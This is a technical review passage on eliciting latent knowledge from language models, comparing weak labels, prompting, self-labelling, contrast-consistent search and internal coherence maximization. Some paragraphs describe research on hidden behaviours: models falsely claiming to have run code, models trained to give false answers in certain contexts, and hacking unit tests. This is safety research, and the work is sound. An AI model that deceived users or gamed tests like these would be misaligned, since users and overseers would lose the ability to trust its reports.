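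The model may have learned very little mathematics from this. In a second set of runs with a different setup, Morris and colleagues report a score of 88.2% on GSM8K for the same untrained model. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from changes in the format or length of its answers. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

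The same training can also have different effects on models of different sizes. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct substantial reasoning performance, while the 1.5B and 7B versions improved little or got worse. A small amount of information can make a large difference, but apparently only to a model that already has most of the ability.

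*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts training in a similar way to detect hidden behaviors. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The researchers trained the model on examples of each behavior using LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The model learned all three behaviors when all of the add-on's parameters were trainable, and nothing when too few were. With 5% trainable, it showed the false claims at 64% of the level reached with all of them, and did not show the other two behaviors at all.

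That last result matters when comparing students by final accuracy, because a model that already has an ability and one that has to learn it may perform equally well when every parameter is trainable.

### When the errors have a pattern

The calculations for weak labels assume independent errors, but real supervisors often repeat the same kind of mistake. Suppose a quarter of the reviews are sarcastic, and the supervisor from the earlier example mislabels all of those and labels the rest correctly, so its labels are 75% accurate. If its errors were independent, 37 labels would be enough to choose between the right rule and its opposite. But the student may also consider a third rule, which takes every review literally. That rule fits all of the labels, while the right rule fits only three quarters of them. Twenty labels will almost certainly include a sarcastic review, which favors the literal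 rule over the right one, and more labels will only favor it more strongly.

The ceiling of 0.189 bits per label also no longer applies. Someone who knew about the sarcasm could correct every mistake, so each label can carry up to a full bit, though some of that information is about the supervisor's habits. Whether the pattern misleads the student depends on how implausible pretraining has made the literal rule. Patterned errors may also explain why Burns and colleagues' students did much worse on SciQ when trained on their supervisors' labels than on labels with random errors.

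A method without labels may not avoid the problem, since the base model learned from text by people who share many of the same misconceptions. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that the simple label-free techniques they tested may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong. A label-free method and a student trained on weak labels could reach the same accuracy there by making the same mistakes.

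## Prompting the strong model instead of training it

The simplest label-free method is zero-shot prompting, where the model's accuracy has to come from pretraining and the wording of the prompt. Most experiments compare prompting with training on gold labels, and only a few compare it with training on weak labels.

### Five labels or a whole training set

Burns and colleagues tried prompting on seven of their language datasets, which cover science, reading comprehension, social situations and ethics. For SciQ, they told the model that a science question and an answer would follow, and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 otherwise. They ran the prompts with no examples (zero-shot) and with five labeled examples (5-shot). The examples had gold labels in some runs and a weak supervisor's labels in others.

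Zero-shot and 5-shot accuracy were poor for most model sizes in the GPT-4 family, even when the five examples had gold labels. Both rose steeply for the larger models. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest model with five gold-labeled examples was almost as accurate as fine-tuning it on gold labels.

Weak labels in the prompt led to lower accuracy than gold ones, and better supervisors led to higher accuracy. Compared with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, a prompt with five weak labels did badly for small students but as well or better for the largest. Fine-tuning generally stayed ahead only when Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. (In later experiments by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, a version of this loss was the only modification that showed possible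 signs of consistent improvement.)

Five yes-or-no labels with 75% accuracy carry less than one bit of information in total if their errors are independent. When such a prompt matches fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels, the remaining labels did not improve accuracy overall. They may still contain useful information, because fine-tuning on more weak labels also gives the student more chances to learn the supervisor's mistakes, and the confidence loss got better results from the same labels.

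Five labels are also so few that most of them can be wrong by chance. This will happen in about 32% of prompts if the labels are 60% accurate, and in about 10% if they are 75% accurate. It may partly explain why weak labels did worse than gold ones, although the instructions already define what 1 and 0 mean, and even random labels in a prompt can give good results.

Only the zero-shot runs use no labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues discuss these runs only in relation to gold labels, but on chess puzzles they compare them with training on weak labels. Zero-shot prompting was hard to beat on the puzzles because the pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Students with much weaker supervisors sometimes scored below the same model without any fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a positive PGR if it outscores its supervisor, even though training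 on the weak labels made the model worse.

### Tasks the model may have seen before

Burns and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained questions similar to their language tasks. They conjecture that such leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks that the model predicts are likely to appear in text. They left this conjecture for future work to test. A future model might have abilities that no human text demonstrates, such as finding flaws in code too complicated for people to follow. A few-shot prompt would encourage such a model to predict what a person would write, while fine-tuning would encourage it to output what it has learned, however it learned it.

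If anything, this kind of leakage supports the claim that the information came from pretraining, since answers that the model has read are part of its prior. But it makes it risky to extend the results to questions that nobody has answered.

As a partial reply, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment on images. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, assigned each of 40,000 ImageNet photographs to one of 1,000 classes. The strong models were two versions of DINO, a vision model that learns from images without labels. They froze each version, trained a linear probe on its features using AlexNet's labels, and tested the probe on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet classified 56.6% of these correctly. The probe on the smaller DINO model scored 60.7%, compared with 63.7% when trained on gold labels, and the probe on the larger one scored 64.2%, compared with 74.9%. The PGRs are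 0.58 and 0.42.

So weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model acquired without seeing the task's labels. The experiment can't show whether prompting would do the same, because DINO doesn't take written prompts. Weak labels are also hard to replace here. Even if DINO's features sorted the photographs perfectly into 1,000 groups, matching the groups to the class names would take about 8,500 bits of information that DINO's pretraining doesn't provide. A language model is much better equipped to make such a match, since it has learned from text what words like "correct" and "favorable" mean.

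### Letting the model label its own examples

Few-shot prompts often work better than zero-shot ones, but they normally require labels. Liu, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-to-Strong Generalization*, had the model produce these labels itself. Their method is a form of bootstrapping:

1. Put a few unlabeled inputs in a prompt and give them random labels. For math problems, use worked solutions with the steps out of order.
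2. Have the model answer a larger set of inputs with this prompt, and record its confidence in each answer. For classification, this is the probability it assigns to the label. For math, the model attempts each problem ten times, and its confidence is the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer.
3. Keep the most confident answers, with equal numbers for each label in classification tasks, and use them as the examples in the next prompt.
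4. Repeat for several rounds, usually four.

In the table, the first classification rows are averages over 17 ordinary tasks, and the "many classes" rows are averages over two tasks, one with 28 emotions and the other with 77 types of banking query. All the classification prompts had 16 examples. The classification scores are macro-F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses and gives every class equal weight. The math scores are accuracies. SVAMP, like GSM8K, is a set of math word problems.

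| Model | Task | Zero-shot | Starting prompt | Zero-to-strong | Gold examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Classification | 40.7 | 43.8 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Classification | 36.1 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Many classes | 21.4 | 2.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Many classes | 23.9 | 2.3 | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K and SVAMP | 53.5 | 38.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 |
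| Mistral-7B | GSM8K and SVAMP | 40.3 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 53.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | GSM8K | 73.7 | 30.3 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | GSM8K | 61.0 | 19.3 | 69.8 | 67.9 |

The method beat zero-shot prompting in every row and either surpassed prompting with gold examples or came within about five points of it. It works because the model's more confident answers are more often right, so each round tends to start from better examples than the last. But when Liu and colleagues ran nine rounds on GSM8K and on the emotion task, scores leveled off, and the accuracy of the selected examples sometimes fell even as the model's confidence in them rose.

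The starting examples can be wrong as long as they are relevant. Liu and colleagues tried eight kinds of faulty worked solutions on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B. Seven led to accuracies of 50% to 54% after four rounds, just below the 55% for gold examples. With the eighth kind, which had nothing to do with the question, accuracy fell from 3.9% to 2.8%. So a person who writes relevant but wrong solutions still gives the model useful information about the task.

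Liu and colleagues compared their method only with gold labels, which is normally a harder test than weak labels. But they used at most 16 gold examples per prompt in the ordinary classification tasks, and drew them at random. Zero-to-strong prompting could choose its examples from a much larger set, and they suggest that this explains why it sometimes beats gold labels. On ordinary classification, Llama-3-8B with zero-to-strong prompting beat the gold prompt by 6.6 points with eight examples, but by only 0.3 with 16. A fairer comparison would apply the same selection to examples with gold labels. The fine-tuning comparison was also unequal. Llama-3-8B scored 31.7 on the emotion task when fine-tuned on labels from the fourth round, compared with 17.2 for gold labels, but the gold labels were only in a prompt. The results show that a model can replace a handful of correct labels with its own,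 but not that it can replace a large training set.

### Correct labels for easy questions

People who can't label hard questions reliably may still be able to label easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether correct labels on easy questions are enough to get good answers to hard ones. They measured the result with the supervision gap recovered, or SGR:

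SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

The three terms are accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and zero-shot. Hase and colleagues count examples in a prompt as training. The formula resembles PGR, but its floor is the strong model's zero-shot accuracy instead of a weaker supervisor's accuracy. They chose this floor because the strong model often does much better without labels than a weaker model does with them.

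The choice of baseline greatly changes the PGR. In the earlier example, the student trained on weak labels scored 75%, which gave a PGR of 0.75 when measured from the supervisor's 60%. Measured from the label-free method's 74%, the student recovers only one of the six points up to the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.17.

With eight or ten examples in the prompt, SGR for Llama-2-70B, a base model from 2023, was between 70% and 100%. For answering college science and math questions, high school examples were 97% as good as college ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, examples from grades 3 to 5 were 96% as good as those from grade 8. Other estimates were much less certain. On StrategyQA, a set of trivia questions that require several facts, SGR was 72% with a margin of error of 93 points.

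Part of the uncertainty arises because labels improved accuracy so little on ARC as a whole, where the model scored 85.9% zero-shot and 91.8% with ten examples. But on GSM8K, it went from 4.8% to 56.2% with eight worked solutions. Eight solutions are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the zero-shot prompt must have failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

Hase and colleagues also simulated imperfect labeling on the college questions, using a linear probe on the same model. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions worked better than training on the hard ones. So a supervisor who is unreliable on hard questions may do better to leave them out. But the benefit of easy labels shrank as the training questions got easier. For college questions, SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and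 colleagues couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the pretraining data.

Burns and colleagues had found a clearer limit in chess. Fine-tuning models on the correct moves for easy puzzles improved average accuracy over all puzzles, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than zero-shot, and sometimes slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a similar conclusion for language tasks. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had performed on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

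P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The fitting procedure estimates both from the models' right and wrong answers. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, fine-tuned a model on the correct answers for one level and tested it on the other nine. The seven models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

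Training on one difficulty level helped mainly on neighboring levels. As the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew, accuracy fell, eventually below zero-shot accuracy. For example, after training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did well on the easier questions, but its performance declined in the harder half.

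The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues mostly defined difficulty by human standards, which Kordi and colleagues found to have little to do with how difficult questions are for models. For example, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving ranked among the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have been easy for Llama-2-70B. Their definition is still more useful for human supervision, because it separates the questions people can label from those they can't.

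The baselines also differ. Hase and colleagues compared easy labels with hard labels, while Kordi and colleagues looked for an improvement over zero-shot. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues' models gained almost nothing from training at any difficulty level, so easy labels could work as well as hard ones and still count as a failure to generalize. Instruction tuning may have already brought out most of what those models could do.

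Fine-tuning itself may cause some of the drops below zero-shot performance. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the solutions that come with MATH, every model got significantly worse, so they had to use correct solutions written by language models instead. Both studies used correct labels throughout their main experiments, so neither compares a label-free method with a weak supervisor. But they show that zero-shot prompting is a necessary baseline, because training on even correct labels can make a model worse.

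### A direct comparison on a newer model

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 study that had AI agents work on chat preferences, tested label-free elicitation and weak labels on the same pair of models. Before the agents started, Anthropic's researchers tuned four earlier methods. One trained the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, on all the weak labels, and another trained it only on the labels the supervisor was confident about. A third used no labels and built on the student's own zero-shot answers. The fourth trained the student to write critiques that would help the supervisor judge better.

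The best of the four methods had a PGR of only 0.23, so ordinary training on weak labels and the label-free method each recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Even equal scores wouldn't show that the prior is sufficient, because the agents got much better results with the same two models, which means that both methods missed most of the available accuracy.

The researchers also ran a zero-shot baseline, using a prompt that Anthropic had highly optimized for its own base models. The prompt is label-free in that it contains no labeled examples for the task. But if people refined it by checking answers on other tasks, it contains some of what they learned from those labels.

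## Contrast-consistent search: finding an answer from consistency alone

Prompting shows only what a model outputs. A model that has learned to imitate human text may output a common misconception even if its internal calculations distinguish it from the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for answers in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

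### From paired statements to a probe

The model itself stays unchanged throughout:

1. Write each question with both possible answers, e.g., "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions.
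4. Train a probe that converts the adjusted activations into a probability that the statement is true.
5. Answer "yes" if the probe gives the "Yes" version a higher probability than the "No" version.

Without step 3, the probe could label every "Yes" version true and every "No" version false. Its labels would be consistent, but its answer to every question would be "yes".

The probe is a weighted sum of the activations, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

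p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here φ(x) stands for the adjusted activations of statement x, θ contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. The part in square brackets is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence loss, which is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. The table gives the losses for four possible outputs on a single pair.

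| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless, so the confidence loss penalizes it. The best constant output is 0.4, which gives a total loss of 0.20, so a probe has to get below 0.20 to do better than one that ignores its input.

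### The original results

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, logical inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over about nine wordings of the prompt. Their baseline was zero-shot prompting, with the cutoff adjusted so that the model gave each answer half the time. Their ceiling was a probe trained on the same activations with gold labels.

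| Model | Zero-shot | CCS | Gold-label probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The average leaves out the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4 points on average, which closed only about a quarter of the gap to the gold-label probe. Without T5, the lead is less than 2 points.

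Not all of these results come from base models. UnifiedQA is a version of T5 trained to answer questions, and Burns, Ye and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on a labeled inference dataset so that they could compare CCS with zero-shot answers. On GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text, CCS reached 61.7%, more than 16 points below the gold-label probe. But the fine-tuning on inference data may not have mattered much. In a small test on Amazon reviews, CCS scored 93.7% with a DeBERTa model without it, about the same as with a model that had it.

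Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. CCS therefore seems to find something more general than the wording of favorable reviews.

Burns, Ye and colleagues also put absurd answers before the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers before the prompt had a similar effect, so the gap may come from the model's trouble with such unusual text rather than from it "knowing" better than it answers. Most of the other models performed well with it.

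### Two places where labels come in

The loss doesn't determine which group of statements is true. A probe that gives every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.1 has a loss of 0.01 on every pair, and a probe that swaps these probabilities has the same loss. Burns, Ye and colleagues scored each probe both ways against the test labels and reported the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from gold labels. Choosing the higher accuracy also slightly inflates scores near chance, so pure guessing on 400 test questions would average about 52%.

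They suggest a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should produce a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts the joint statement in is then the false one. This requires a model that can evaluate the joint statement, and they propose it only in principle. A majority vote of a few hundred weak labels could also determine the sign.

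The datasets also helped, though less obviously, because Burns, Ye and colleagues had balanced them so that both answers were equally common. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when they aren't. The subtraction in step 3 may be partly responsible. Suppose that along some direction the activations are +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time, the "Yes" versions average 0.8, and subtracting this leaves the true ones at 0.2. The "No" versions average −0.8, so the false ones move from −1 to −0.2. In nine out of ten pairs, the difference between true and false shrinks from 2 to 0.4. Someone without gold labels can't balance the data to prevent this.

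### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in the way CCS requires. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet this requirement. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters. It would output 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

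They also proved a result about probes that aren't perfect. For this they corrected the confidence loss, which in its original form favors probabilities near 0 over those near 1:

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

With this correction, reversing a probe's outputs on any set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.02 in both cases. For 100 questions, such reversals give 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and the correct set has the same loss as all the others.

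As Farquhar and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that CCS will learn an arbitrary feature, because a linear probe can't compute everything and training finds some directions more easily than others. But GPT-J has 4,096 activations per layer, so with 600 training pairs and one prompt, a linear probe can still generally reproduce almost any set of answers to the training questions. Its answers to new questions depend on which features are salient, meaning easy to pick out from the activations when nothing indicates which one is wanted.

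Farquhar and colleagues tested this with Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and an instruction-tuned version of T5. Besides CCS, they tried k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied both to the differences between paired activations.

In one experiment, half of the movie-review prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", assigned at random. The probes were supposed to detect whether the review was favorable. With Chinchilla-70B, accuracy fell to about 50% for all the label-free methods. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the 50 CCS probes did so perfectly. Probes trained on gold labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the answer. The instruction-tuned T5 was less affected by the added words.

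In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues randomly inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt had also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her answer might well be a good prediction of the next word. They add that the probe may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice.

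They also wrote examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, deliberately misclassifies texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B then gave Alice's wrong answers for new texts about companies, while the other label-free methods mostly gave the right ones. This result may depend on the model, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce it with three other models, where CCS stayed accurate.

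Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 probes, whereas the original procedure keeps only the one with the lowest loss out of ten, which would hide some of the variation. But choosing by loss doesn't help when a probe that tracks an irrelevant feature has a loss just as low.

These results undermine the claim that CCS finds knowledge because knowledge is consistent. CCS finds a salient feature, which on ordinary datasets often matches the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more logical rules would solve the problem, because a model can also represent what a particular person or group believes, and those beliefs may follow the same rules.

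Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so a few bits of information would be enough to choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because predicting internet text requires tracking what many different groups believe. But a few hundred weak labels can be enough to choose among 1,000 rules, so the number of candidates may not be the main difficulty. A feature that represents what the supervisors believe is much harder to rule out, because their labels will fit that feature better than they fit the truth.

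### Where the accuracy comes from

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights on UnifiedQA and GPT-J. Roger used only datasets on which a gold-label probe scored at least 90%. On some of the easy datasets, random probes averaged 75% after Roger chose the better sign.

A simple calculation shows how salient the answer must be for this to happen. Suppose the difference between the two versions' activations is a fixed shift, whose sign depends on the right answer, plus random noise spread over many directions. Random directions will then average 75% accuracy if the shift accounts for half of the total variance, and 60% if it accounts for a tenth. So on those easy datasets, the right answer was one of the largest differences between the two versions before any probe was trained.

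Training still helps. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy eliminates four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. But simpler training does almost as well as CCS. In the original paper, PCA on the differences between paired activations averaged 70.1% and another clustering method 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. The paired statements seem to matter more than the loss. The two versions of a question differ in little besides which one is true, so subtracting one's activations from the other's removes most of the irrelevant information.

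Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also agreed on more questions than their accuracies alone would predict. Some of that agreement could come from questions that are hard for both. They describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, but this isn't quite right. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction, after subtracting the averages. Laurito and colleagues point out that

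Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for an average over all pairs. The squared terms are large when both versions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the versions fall on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA maximizes the total, so it favors much the same directions as CCS. Fry and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, similarly found that a different loss could produce a probe with nearly the same weights.

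Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Depending on the dataset, average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. Preventing constant outputs in other ways didn't make up for removing the confidence loss, so the confidence loss must do more than prevent them. They found that it pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot. This helps because a probe along a direction with hardly any variation gives every statement a value near 0.5, which is trivially consistent.

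Accurate probes may not be consistent. Roger found that the loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.20, higher than the loss from a constant output. For example, a probe that outputs 0.99 for a true statement and 0.6 for its negation has a loss of 0.71, but it still gives the right answer because 0.99 is higher than 0.6.

Roger also trained 20 probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy declined only slightly, for example from 92% to 91% between the first two on UnifiedQA. Roger concluded that finding the model's beliefs among so many candidates would take at least 20 bits of information. Burns replied that the choice of probe doesn't matter if the probes sort statements in the same way. Roger's results give this some support, since removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and average false statement, reduced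 the accuracy of both CCS and gold-label probes to about 50%. The 20 probes probably each picked up part of this difference.

### Attempts to remove the distractions

"Banana" can mislead CCS even though the word ends both versions of a prompt and might be expected to cancel out. Laurito and colleagues attribute this to models' ability to represent combinations of features. Suppose the activations have a direction that is +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. For every review, one version is then at +1 and the other at −1, as CCS requires. Half of the "positive" versions end in each word, so their average along this direction is zero and step 3 changes nothing.

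Their remedy, cluster normalization, groups the questions by the average of the two versions' activations, which reflects what the versions have in common. It then subtracts the averages separately within each group. If one group contains all the "Banana" reviews, every "positive" version is at +1 along the misleading direction, and the subtraction moves them all to zero. True and false versions can still be told apart as long as about half of the reviews in each group are favorable.

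In tests with random words on Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of PCA from 51% to 81%. A gold-label probe reached 94%. But the two versions also share the review itself. If the clustering separated favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, all the "positive" versions in one group would be true, and subtracting their average would erase the feature the probe was meant to find. Laurito and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish what a model knows from what it predicts a character would say.

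Schouten and Bloem instead examine several consistent directions at once. They replace probe training with an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation that ranks directions by how strongly the two versions take opposite values. This method is about as accurate as CCS and doesn't depend on random starting weights. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. The next direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS probes. Schouten and Bloem still had to read examples and check gold labels to find out what each direction represented.

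*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which extends CCS, interprets these probes more boldly, treating their output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. The experiments with irrelevant words and the COPA result show that this interpretation needs to be checked on each dataset.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) provides better evidence that probes can find information the model doesn't output. Its experiments used models trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, trained with or without labels, generalized well from contexts with truthful answers to those with false ones, and from easy examples to hard ones. The models apparently still represented the right answer when they had learned to output a false one.

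### What CCS shows about the prior

CCS doesn't change the model, so whatever its probes detect was already in the activations. This makes it clearer evidence than fine-tuning that a model contains information about the answers, though the probe's accuracy limits how much CCS can show.

That accuracy was usually well below that of a probe trained on the same activations with gold labels, by an average of 12.5 points in the original experiments. Some of the difference may come from quirks of each dataset that only a probe with labels can learn, but the rest is information the model had that CCS didn't find. CCS has also fallen behind other label-free methods. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it scored 67.0% on grade-school math and 63.0% on TruthfulQA, 10 and 28 points below ICM, even though they used gold labels to choose its sign and the best layer.

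The original paper didn't train any students on weak labels, so it doesn't show that the two approaches match. It supports the claim that the prior contains much of the answer, but not the claim that labels are redundant. The "Banana" experiment shows what labels can add. The activations contained both the review's sentiment and its last word, and the label-free methods picked the last word. Even fairly inaccurate labels would agree with the sentiment more often than with a randomly chosen last word, so they could show which feature was wanted.

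## Internal coherence maximization: labels the model finds predictable from one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) also uses a consistency rule, but it relies mainly on a requirement that CCS lacks, which is that the model can predict the labels from one another. ICM labels many examples together and searches for labels that meet this requirement. If a base model is given 100 math solutions marked right or wrong and can confidently predict the mark on the next one, the marks probably follow a rule that the model has already learned. Wen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and revised their experiments in January 2026.

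### Scoring a set of labels

To measure how predictable a label is, ICM builds a prompt from all the other examples and their labels, adds the example in question, and takes the probability that the base model gives to its label. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole set D:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and labels)

Here xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The sum is zero if the model assigns probability 1 to every label, and negative otherwise.

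A set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict, so ICM counts contradictions as well. Two different answers to the same math problem can't both be true, and reply A can't be better than B while B is better than A. If I(D) is the number of contradictions, the score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

The weight α starts at 50, though Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

They illustrate the score with four statements:

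1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without doing the job. Of the 16 ways to label the statements, only four give opposite labels to statements 1 and 2 and to statements 3 and 4. The table scores those four and the one that labels every statement true. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, the same for every label in a row.

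| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the others | αP(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.20 | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.20 | −322 | 0 | −322 |
| All true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The third and fourth rows score badly because they give honesty and hacking unit tests the same label, which no common concept does. The first two rows both follow a single concept, but the second does so with the labels reversed. The first scores higher because the statements contain the word "harmless", and the model has learned from text what that means. So the wording of the task provides the bit of information that CCS has to get from gold labels.

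The last row has the best score even though it contains two contradictions, each of which the formula counts twice. With α at 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs them. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search removes them in a separate step.

The wording may also matter less as the number of labels grows. A model that has seen 100 reversed labels in a prompt may be almost certain that the next one is reversed too, and then P(D) is close to zero, its maximum, for both the right and the reversed labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* compares ICM with a similar objective in which the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. This objective sums the log probabilities of the labels, and the negative of that sum is their total code length, as in prequential coding. If a model gives the right set a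 probability of 99% and the reversed set 1%, encoding the right set takes 0.01 bits and encoding the reversed set takes 6.6, so this objective favors the right set. Mutual predictability doesn't distinguish between them, because in both sets every label follows with certainty from the others. Which set ICM finds may therefore depend on how the search begins.

### The search

A set of 2,560 yes-or-no examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labelings, far too many to score. ICM instead uses a version of simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse result early on so that it doesn't get stuck:

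1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabeled examples that share a consistency rule with labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the others.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
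5. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by some amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
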